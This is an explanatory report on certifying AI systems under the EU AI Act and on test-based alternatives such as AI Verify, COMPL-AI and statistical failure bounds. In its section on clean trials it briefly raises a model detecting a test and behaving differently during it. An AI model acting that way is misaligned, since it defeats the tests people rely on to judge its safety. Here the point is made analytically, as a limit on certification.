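The common specifications in the second row are technical rules that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can write if no suitable standards are available.

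Police forces that use AI systems to assess the reliability of evidence, and banks that use them to score borrowers, therefore buy products that the makers assessed themselves. According to the preamble to the Act, certifiers had too little experience with such systems for outside assessment to be the general rule from the start. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to points 2 to 8, but only by adopting further legislation.

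Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer may use that option for a high-risk AI product only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Under the same paragraph, a product does not need an outside assessment merely because it contains an AI safety component. The amendment also adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for controlling design, testing and later changes.

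### From internal control to the CE mark

Internal control under Annex VI has three steps. The CV vendor verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the software meets Articles 9 to 15, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. These steps take substantial work, but the vendor can assign them to the people who built the software.

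The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act, and lists any harmonised standards the provider relied on. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It also registers the system in a public EU database and applies the CE mark, which can be digital for purely digital products.

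A buyer can tell from the mark whether a notified body took part, because that body's identification number must follow the letters "CE". The CV software's mark will have no number, because it records only the vendor's own conclusion.

### What a notified body adds

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. The notified body can examine the training data, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also obtain access to the trained model when other ways of checking have failed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, by contrast, may complete its audit without seeing any training data.

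If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for biometrics and other Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products (Article 44). The body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it early if the system stops meeting the requirements. A self-assessed system has no certificate to expire. Its provider must keep its declaration up to date but does not have to repeat the assessment every few years.

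Both kinds of system need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, notes that changes which the provider determined and documented in advance are exempt. If the CV vendor described its monthly retraining in the original documentation, including the limits within which performance may vary, it can retrain the model without a new assessment. It would need one if it replaced the ranking model with an agent that interviews applicants.

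Requiring reassessment after a substantial change is a clear advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, whose surveillance audits follow a fixed schedule whether or not the provider has changed its model. But a provider can avoid reassessments by describing its future changes very broadly. A notified body can object to such a plan when it first reads the documentation. Under internal control, nobody outside the provider reads the documentation unless an authority asks for it, and the provider is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

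### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications that a developer can build to and an assessor can check. The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers can comply another way, but they must then show from scratch that their solution is good enough.

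The first such standard is EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation. It has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 under the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

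The law regulates individual AI systems, but its first harmonised standard, EN 18286, applies to organisations. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists 13 things it must include, such as test procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. Following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the provisions that the standard covers, as the European Commission states in its request to the standards bodies. An annex to each harmonised standard, usually called Annex ZA, matches its clauses to those provisions. Even if the annex to EN 18286 also lists the basic duty to draw up technical documentation, the standard leaves almost all of Articles 9 to 15 uncovered.

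A quality management standard can require a provider to have procedures for human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but the CV vendor would still have to work out for itself how representative its CVs must be. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which publicizes the standard, may give a different impression because it promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI and mentions measures in all three areas.

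The standards that might help were not ready in 2026. CEN-CENELEC sent its draft of *AI Risk Management* (2026) to national members for comment in May. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging, was also a draft in July.

### What a biometrics provider must do in the meantime

Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned fans in a football stadium's camera footage, in a country where the law allows this. The company can't choose to assess itself, even if it follows EN 18286 exactly.

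Article 43 allows a biometrics provider to use internal control if it has applied harmonised standards to show that its system meets the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. EN 18286 covers quality management, which falls under Article 17 in Section 3, so it does little or nothing to meet this condition. *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, lists the cases in which the notified-body procedure is compulsory, including when harmonised standards do not exist, when the provider applied them only in part, and when the Commission published them with a restriction.

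The stadium company must therefore apply to a notified body of its choice. For half of the assessment, the examination of its quality management system, the company can rely on the presumption of conformity from EN 18286. For the other half, it has to explain in the technical documentation how it has met Articles 9 to 15 without standards, including why its rate of false matches is acceptable and how its test images resemble a real crowd. If it sold the software to the police instead, it couldn't choose its assessor, because a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

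If the software runs on the company's own general-purpose model, the amended Act makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, responsible for the assessment. The Commission must then assign the work to a notified body, and the provider pays for it.

The choice of notified bodies may be narrow at first. Member states designate each body for particular types of AI system and notify the Commission, which lists it in a public database. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for amending the AI Act. Notified bodies that already assess other regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, only about six months before the duties for AI in those products begin.

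The lack of standards means more outside scrutiny for biometric systems, but still none for the CV vendor. The vendor assesses its own system whether or not standards exist, so until they are available it both interprets the requirements and decides whether it has met them.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard to which companies can be certified, is unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the Act, although both concern how an organisation manages its AI. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission says that it found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

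The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the harms that matter are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means its effect on the organisation's objectives. For the CV vendor, a biased ranking is a risk under both definitions. But if the bias affects only a small group of applicants who are unlikely to complain, and correcting it would delay a profitable release, a vendor that thinks mainly of its own objectives could rate the risk as minor. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to assess the effects on individuals, but leaves it more freedom than the Act does to decide how much they count.

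A company also has more choice under ISO/IEC 42001 than under Article 17 of the EU AI Act. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it proposes the scope and gives reasons for any controls it leaves out. Article 17 specifies what the quality management system must include and requires it to cover the provider's high-risk products.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not give a provider the presumption, because that depends on a reference in the Official Journal and the Commission has not published one for ISO/IEC 42001. This is true even though ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, and even if the certifier is accredited. A provider can gain the presumption by following EN 18286, without any certificate. Much of a company's work for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, such as its records, training and internal audits, will still be useful for EN 18286.

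### General-purpose models

This procedure does not apply to a general-purpose model itself. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can't obtain a CE mark or certificate for a model under the Act. Their duties come from a separate chapter, and they can use a code of practice to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for these models.

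The law relies on supervision instead. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict, withdraw or recall it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such an evaluation could be more thorough than a conformity assessment, but the Commission chooses when to carry one out, and a developer can release a new model without prior approval.

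A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model must still put that system through the conformity assessment required by Article 43. The model's adherence to the EU code of practice therefore does not show an employer that a CV-ranking tool built on it conforms to the Act.

### Delay and cost

The most obvious complaint about the legal approach is that it has not started. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months from 2 August 2027, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's new deadline of August 2025.

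More delays are possible. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for the presumption to be available on 2 December. Providers would then have no time to apply them before the duties begin, so they need the standards much earlier. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

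The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A CV vendor that launches in November 2027 could therefore avoid an assessment that a competitor launching in January 2028 must carry out. The exemption may not last long for most products, because software changes often, but it gives vendors little incentive to improve a bad one.

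The preamble to the Digital Omnibus acknowledges that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late standards and national frameworks. Compliance is mostly a fixed cost, so it is much harder on small vendors. If documentation, testing and quality management cost a hypothetical €200,000 for one product, that is €20 per licence for a vendor with 10,000 licences, but €400 per licence for a vendor with 500. The higher figure is far more than the €150 that employers were willing to pay for the careful vendor's software in the earlier example.

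The amended Act tries to help smaller providers by simplifying documentation and scaling quality management duties to the provider's size. Providers of every size must still ensure the level of protection that the Act requires. They should, because biased software from a small firm harms an applicant as much as biased software from a large one. If a product can't earn enough to cover the cost of finding out whether it discriminates, keeping it off the market may be the correct result, but the cost of producing documents that nobody reads is harder to justify.

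### Is self-assessment enough?

The procedure for the CV software has all the legal mechanisms of product safety but no independent check before sale. The vendor is legally responsible for its declaration, and an authority can demand its documentation later, but this deters a careless vendor only if someone is likely to check.

Suppose the vendor has 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million, and would save €100,000 by skipping its bias tests. The maximum fine for a company this size that breaches a provider's duties is 3% of turnover, or €600,000. (Large companies face up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.) Even if authorities always imposed the maximum, they would have to catch one such vendor in six to make skipping the tests unprofitable. The vendor would also lose sales if its system were withdrawn, so somewhat fewer inspections might be enough. An authority with a handful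 of AI specialists and thousands of systems to supervise would still struggle to inspect that many.

Requiring a notified body to assess every system would solve this problem but create others. There may be too few competent assessors even for biometrics, and a long queue would delay good products along with bad ones. In most cases the provider also chooses and pays the notified body, so the check is less independent than it sounds. A sensible compromise would keep internal control for now and extend outside assessment one category at a time, as assessors gain experience. The Commission already has the power to do this. Hiring would be a reasonable place to start, because applicants seldom learn why the software rejected them and so can't easily complain.

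### Who writes the standards

A harmonised standard is written by a private organisation but has legal effects once the Commission has published a reference to it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argues that large companies dominate JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards. According to Euronews (2025), the group found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of those working on AI in the French national standards body, 50% in the British one and 58% in the Dutch one.

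The Commission's statements on this are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The accounts could differ because the membership had changed, because some experts did not answer, or because "independents" include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders can't tell which, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics on whom the members represent.

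Industry has good reasons to be involved, since companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. Other groups have had some influence too. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, but this has to cover its work on every kind of standard.

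The Commission also checks the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. After the Commission publishes a reference, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 and closed it on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and suggested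 how. An Ombudsman's inquiry could not settle whether the resulting standards are any good.

How much it matters who writes a standard probably depends on what the standard covers. Few people outside the industry will mind if engineers from large companies decide the format of a log file. But how much worse a CV ranker should be allowed to treat older applicants is a political question. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that standards should never define ethical values or fundamental rights.

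In practice the standards may avoid such questions. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than on outcomes, and that a CE mark would not guarantee an unbiased system. Focusing on process keeps the committee out of politics, but it leaves the CV vendor to set its own limit, which is surely worse from BEUC's point of view. It might be better for the Commission to set such limits itself in common specifications. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended these for concerns about safety and fundamental rights that the standards don't address. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

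## The case for basing certification on measured performance

The CV vendor could keep a thorough risk register, minute its fairness meetings and sign a complete declaration of conformity while its software ranks women below equally qualified men. An auditor who samples the vendor's records may find them all in order, but swapping the first names on a thousand CVs and running them through the software again would probably reveal the problem in an afternoon.

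People who want certificates to rest on measured performance point to cases such as CV-screening software. A test measures what the software does to applicants, and a second laboratory with the same software and CVs should get much the same number. To pass, a careless vendor has to improve its product or get hold of the test in advance, because €20 worth of paperwork won't be enough. If the test is automated, the vendor can rerun it on each release instead of waiting for the next yearly audit, which helps when the software changes every month. And if the certificate states a figure, buyers can compare certified vendors.

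MLCommons (2026), an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 for not specifying the measurements that would show whether a model stays within acceptable risk limits.

### How benchmarks can feed standards

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) traces the word "benchmark" to fixing a rifle to a bench and comparing where several identical shots land, which was more repeatable than using a human marksman. The paper describes benchmarks as informal standards, which researchers develop without a standards body's drafting, review and approval procedures. Certification generally relies on formal standards, so a benchmark usually has to become part of one before a certifier can use it.

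Performance certification needs two kinds of technical standard. A test method is a definitive procedure that produces a result, and a specification is an explicit set of requirements. For personal care robots, ISO 13482 sets the safety requirements, and a companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes the tests. A good benchmark is close to being a test method, but it doesn't become a specification until someone adds limits.

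Tests can cover a whole system or a single component. The EU's RockIn robot competition did both, scoring whole robots on tasks and subsystems separately. The CV vendor could likewise test its full ranking and, separately, the component that extracts dates and job titles. A product certificate would need the test of the full ranking, because the ranking can be unfair even when the extraction is perfect.

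Singapore is now trying to bring this approach to generative AI. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard aims to make test results reproducible and comparable. It would supply the test method but not the specification a system must meet.

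### AI Verify

In May 2022, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that turns broad principles into tests. The non-profit AI Verify Foundation now develops it. A May 2025 update extended the framework to generative AI, according to the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

The *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* has 11 principles, including transparency, safety, robustness and fairness. For each principle, it lists desired outcomes, the processes that should achieve them, and the evidence that the company should have for each process. For example, one outcome under fairness is a quantitative analysis of the model's predictions. To achieve it, the company chooses a fairness metric and measures how error rates differ between groups, and the test results are the evidence.

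A large part of AI Verify, however, is a questionnaire about management. For most processes, the evidence is a document. The company marks each check "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable" and can add an explanation. The online version has 106 such checks. The original toolkit had technical tests for only three of the 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness.

The company also makes the choices that determine whether its results look good. The system's owner picks the fairness metric. The framework gives ten examples for classification models alone, and a model can do well on one metric and badly on another. For generative AI, the framework suggests that people such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores are acceptable, but at the CV vendor these people's bonuses might depend on the launch.

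The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report for an invented company, covering a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The summary lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which only means that the software finished them. Of 85 process checks, the company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not applicable" to 24.

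The test results are poor. The model classified 50% of the original cases correctly, which is no better than chance because there are only two possible answers. Its accuracy fell to 26% on altered data, and the report suggests ways to make the model more robust. Gender and race are among the eight features that drive the predictions, which should concern a lender legally. The selected fairness measures differed by at most 0.04 between the genders, and the report recommends no further action if the company considers the difference negligible and acceptable. These results come from dummy data, but a real company with equally poor results would also receive a report.

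The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* adds that AI Verify does not guarantee that a tested system will be completely safe or free from risks or biases. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, says AI Verify was meant to let companies test their own systems and to give them a common basis for declaring results.

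An AI Verify report is not a certificate, but it can be more informative than one. A bank that read the sample report would learn that 29 processes were missing and that the model performed no better than chance, whereas a certification body keeps most of its findings confidential. However, a company with a report like that may decide not to show it to anyone.

### Risk labels and accredited testers

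MLCommons has moved closer to a label based on test results. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* reports that the benchmark gives safety grades to widely used language models. In February 2026 the association announced an assurance programme that would add a risk label for managers and other non-specialists. Developers could test their models on private benchmarks while tuning them and then take an official test. The association's terms of use restrict the AILuminate name to official published results (MLCommons), much as a certifier controls the use of its mark.

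The announcement gives no pass mark, so the label may work like the energy label on a fridge, which grades the appliance and leaves the decision to the buyer. That is sensible when buyers differ in how much risk they can accept. But when an employer buys CV software with a low grade, most of the harm falls on applicants, whereas people who buy an inefficient fridge pay the higher electricity bills themselves.

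Other organisations are building parts that a certification scheme could use. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with three image-analysis tasks (ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026)). Using unseen data makes it much harder to train a model on the test. In June the American accreditation body ANAB accredited NVIDIA's Halos laboratory to inspect robots and other physical AI systems, and it describes this as a foundation for future certification (ANAB, 2026). The laboratory's clients build their systems with NVIDIA's own Halos technology, so buyers should ask how independent it is.

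Singapore has begun accrediting firms that test AI systems. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the first five firms, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, received accreditation in October. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific testing skills. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee or certify that the AI systems themselves are completely safe. A firm's assessment also doesn't cover later updates or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software.

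### An emotion recogniser before and after repair

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, published in January 2026, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald assessed a real system, repaired it and assessed it again. The system recognises emotions for an art installation called RIOT. A webcam films a visitor watching an interactive film, and the plot changes with the visitor's expression.

Autischer and colleagues took their criteria from the AI Assessment Catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about a single AI application and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor gathers technical data and documents, then uses them to argue that the system is trustworthy in that respect. Autischer and colleagues assessed only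 reliability and fairness, which they rated as medium risk for the installation. They left out other dimensions with the same rating for lack of time.

The original software was no longer maintained, so it was rebuilt as a small neural network, with about 1,700 parameters, that sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. The model classified about 54% of the validation images correctly, which looks tolerable for a choice among four emotions.

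Further testing showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% if it had spread its confidence evenly over the four emotions. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its confidence, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39 for four options, so it typically rated all four emotions as almost equally likely. Nothing in the existing documentation, which concentrated on accuracy, indicated this.

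They couldn't assess fairness at first, because the images came without information on race, gender or age. When they used another program to estimate these, they found that the faces were disproportionately white and concentrated in the middle age groups. The training data also included no simulated head coverings.

To make the repair, they built a network with more than 300,000 parameters, added a third collection of photographs and labelled every image by gender, race and age group. They also trained the model on altered copies of the images, such as ones with poor lighting or a covered forehead.

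| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9%, on validation images | 68.2%, on test images |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by gender | Not measured | Female 69.8%, male 66.2% |
| Accuracy by race | Not measured | Caucasian nearly 70%, Asian 67%, African-American 62% |
| Accuracy by age | Not measured | Above 68% up to age 69; 45.6% from age 70 |
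| Accuracy on blurred images | Not measured | 54.9% |

The new accuracy exceeded the required minimum of 60%, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

The study makes a good case for testing, since a fault like the low confidence can go unnoticed when the documents look adequate. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. Between the two measurements, the team added new photographs and removed half of those labelled "calm".

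The rise in confidence is also ambiguous, because some of it may come from the change in training method. The first method did not depend on the size of the model's output scores, while the second rewarded the model for being confident in the right answer. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all test images, the repaired model is now overconfident, because it is right only 68.2% of the time.

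The fairness result is the most doubtful. Autischer and colleagues judged the gaps acceptable without stating a limit, although accuracy for people over 70 was more than 20 points lower than for everyone else. They did not fix this because they couldn't find more photographs and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the system was used for anything else. Their reasoning is reasonable for an art installation, but a vendor of CV-screening software could make the same argument about applicants over 60. An outsider should therefore decide which groups a developer may disregard.

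Passing the catalogue does not establish legal conformity. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, the harmonised standards for the system's technical requirements were missing, and completing a questionnaire isn't one of the AI Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also have to rule out prohibited uses, such as most emotion recognition at work and in schools, set up a quality management system and monitor the system after sale. Because the Act classes emotion recognition with biometrics, the provider would also need a notified body as long as the harmonised standards are missing.

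### What a run of clean trials can prove

To certify that failures are rare, an assessor has to know how many trials are enough. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without any failure is then (1 − p)^n. The assessor finds the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

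Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A higher true failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. This is useful evidence, but a system with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials aren't enough to establish that. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

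The same reasoning applies when a system fails more often. In the earlier example, a standard allowed a change of name to alter the ranking in at most 10% of paired CVs, and the vendor scored 92%. That score is good evidence that the vendor meets the standard only if it tested enough pairs. If the ranking changed in 8 of 100 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, which is over the limit. If it changed in 80 of 1,000, the upper bound is about 9.6%, which is within it. A certificate based on test results should therefore state the number of trials as well as the score.

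These bounds hold only if the trials resemble real use, are independent, and test the same system that customers will use. Results from the CVs of 3,000 Dutch engineers are weak evidence of how a system treats Spanish nurses. If the tester makes 3,000 pairs by trying 100 name changes on each of 30 CVs, the trials are not independent. In the worst case, they provide little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the bound is about 10%. If the vendor replaces the model, the earlier trials no longer count unless the vendor can show that the change makes no difference. Running more trials also doesn't help if the model can detect a test and behave differently during it.

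Retries also weaken the evidence. Software that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the vendor can take the test 20 times with fresh samples and submit only the best result, the chance of at least one failure-free run is 64%. A certification scheme would have to register every attempt in advance and count the failed ones.

### Who should set the acceptable failure rate

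A calculation of this kind gives an upper bound on a system's failure rate, but someone must still decide what rate is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose separating the two tasks. First, a competent authority publicly sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, within which the system must work, which might include changes in lighting or wording. A tester then calculates the upper bound, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

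The developer can help to define ε, since it knows how customers will use the system, but Levy and Perl insist that the developer must not choose δ. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. This would be a big change for the CV vendor, which now sets its own limit. Politicians may be reluctant to announce an acceptable rate of wrong decisions, but vendors already set that rate in private.

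For the calculation, Levy and Perl use two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to the model's internals. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the model fail, including failures too rare to appear in the sample. gRoMA repeats the process for a random selection of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

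The methods have done well in small trials. For collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers researchers calculated, and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. When researchers gave language models text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, which removes the formal guarantee, but in one comparison the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value.

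Levy and Perl's main example is much more ambitious. They consider an emergency braking system for cars and adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They call this a proof of concept and did not certify a real car, which the method as described could not do. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of 6%, but far too large to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. The margin of error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Shrinking it to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs, or 73,000 years of testing at a million photographs per second. A margin of half a percentage point would take only 92,000 photographs, so the approach could work for less demanding limits.

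The braking certificate would also cover less than a driver might assume. gRoMA starts from photographs the model already classifies correctly, so it bounds how often glare or a scratched lens would make the car miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have detected, but not how often it misses pedestrians in the original photographs. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, conditions outside ε and fairness, so the CV vendor would need a different test for bias, such as the paired CVs.

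Their aviation example partly supports the other side. The limit of one in a billion applies to critical aircraft functions, such as flight control. For software, the standard DO-178 requires a fully traceable development process, and Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under it failed. Even with very strict numerical limits, aviation thus relies heavily on checking how engineers work, presumably because nobody can test software for billions of hours before its first flight.

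### Mathematical certificates

In computer science, "certificate" can also mean a proved bound on a model's behaviour. For example, researchers have used automated theorem-proving tools to verify exact safety properties of ACAS Xu, a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Such a proof covers every input in a defined range, so there is no failure rate to estimate within that range.

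These proofs are hard to obtain for large models. According to Levy and Perl, the verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow explosively with the size of the network. They say such methods can handle at most a few thousand neurons, and the prover also needs full access to the model. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write that engineers still have limited ability to guarantee how generative models behave. They propose monitoring and correcting a model while it runs, as aircraft control systems do, instead of relying on training alone.

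Even a perfect proof may concern the wrong property. If the CV vendor deletes every applicant's name before the software ranks the CVs, the vendor can prove that changing a name will never alter the ranking. But the software may still rank women lower because their CVs mention a women's football team or a career break.

A mathematical certificate does not show whether the proved property matters, whether real inputs fall within the range it covers, or whether the vendor sold the version of the model that the proof covers. It needs no issuing authority, because anyone with the model and the proof can check it. An institutional certificate depends on a certification body's decision, which may rest on samples and professional judgement rather than a proved bound.

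RoMA's upper bound is also a calculation, but it holds only at a stated confidence level and only if the statistical assumptions are true. A certification body could accept such a bound, or a full proof, as evidence for its own decision. A vendor that advertises a "certified robust" model may mean only that its own engineers did the calculation.

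## Why a benchmark result is not a certificate

Buyers are more likely to see a leaderboard than a statistical bound or a proof. The Swiss company LatticeFlow AI, for example, publishes an "EU AI Act Compliance Leaderboard" that ranks language models by their scores on COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks the company built with ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) states that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance" and that its results have no legal force. But it is a serious attempt to get from the text of the Act to test scores, so it shows well how much work remains between a score and a certificate.

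### How COMPL-AI turns the Act into scores

Guldimann and colleagues started from six principles in the preamble to the Act: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. They collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, translated them into 18 technical requirements and assigned each to a principle. Then they looked for public benchmarks that could measure these technical requirements.

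COMPL-AI has benchmarks for 12 of its 18 technical requirements, according to *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a dashboard built on COMPL-AI for the bank BNP Paribas. Two of the others, corrigibility and explainability, have no agreed technical definition. The provider fills in a form for two more, environmental impact and a general description of the model. The last two are summaries of other results. Human oversight has no technical requirements because it depends on the people and software around a model, and COMPL-AI tests only the model.

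In October 2024 the team published results for 12 models, with scores from 0 to 1. Four of them show the pattern.

| Principle | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-70B | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Well-being | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
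| Overall | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the other five. Privacy and well-being hardly vary between models, and together they add almost 0.40 to every overall score. The average of the remaining three scores is 0.55 for Mistral-7B and 0.74 for GPT-4 Turbo. Averaging also lets a good result make up for a bad one. Under the Act, a high-risk system has to meet every requirement, so good privacy can't make up for discrimination.

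The privacy scores are the least informative. Guldimann and colleagues explain that every model scored 1 for protecting personal data because current benchmarks couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none has a built-in watermark, though a provider could add one outside the model. The team couldn't test the training data because it had no access to them. Only nine of the 18 requirements produced scores that distinguish between models.

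### Seven steps from a score to a certificate

Suppose the CV vendor built its software on GPT-4 Turbo and wants a certificate that the software is fair. The vendor starts with the model's fairness score of 0.68.

| What a certificate needs | What the vendor has | Who or what could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A mapping from the rules to a measurement | One research team's interpretation | Lawmakers or standards bodies |
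| A justified pass mark | Nothing | Lawmakers or standards bodies |
| The exact system and version | The name of a model | Better test software |
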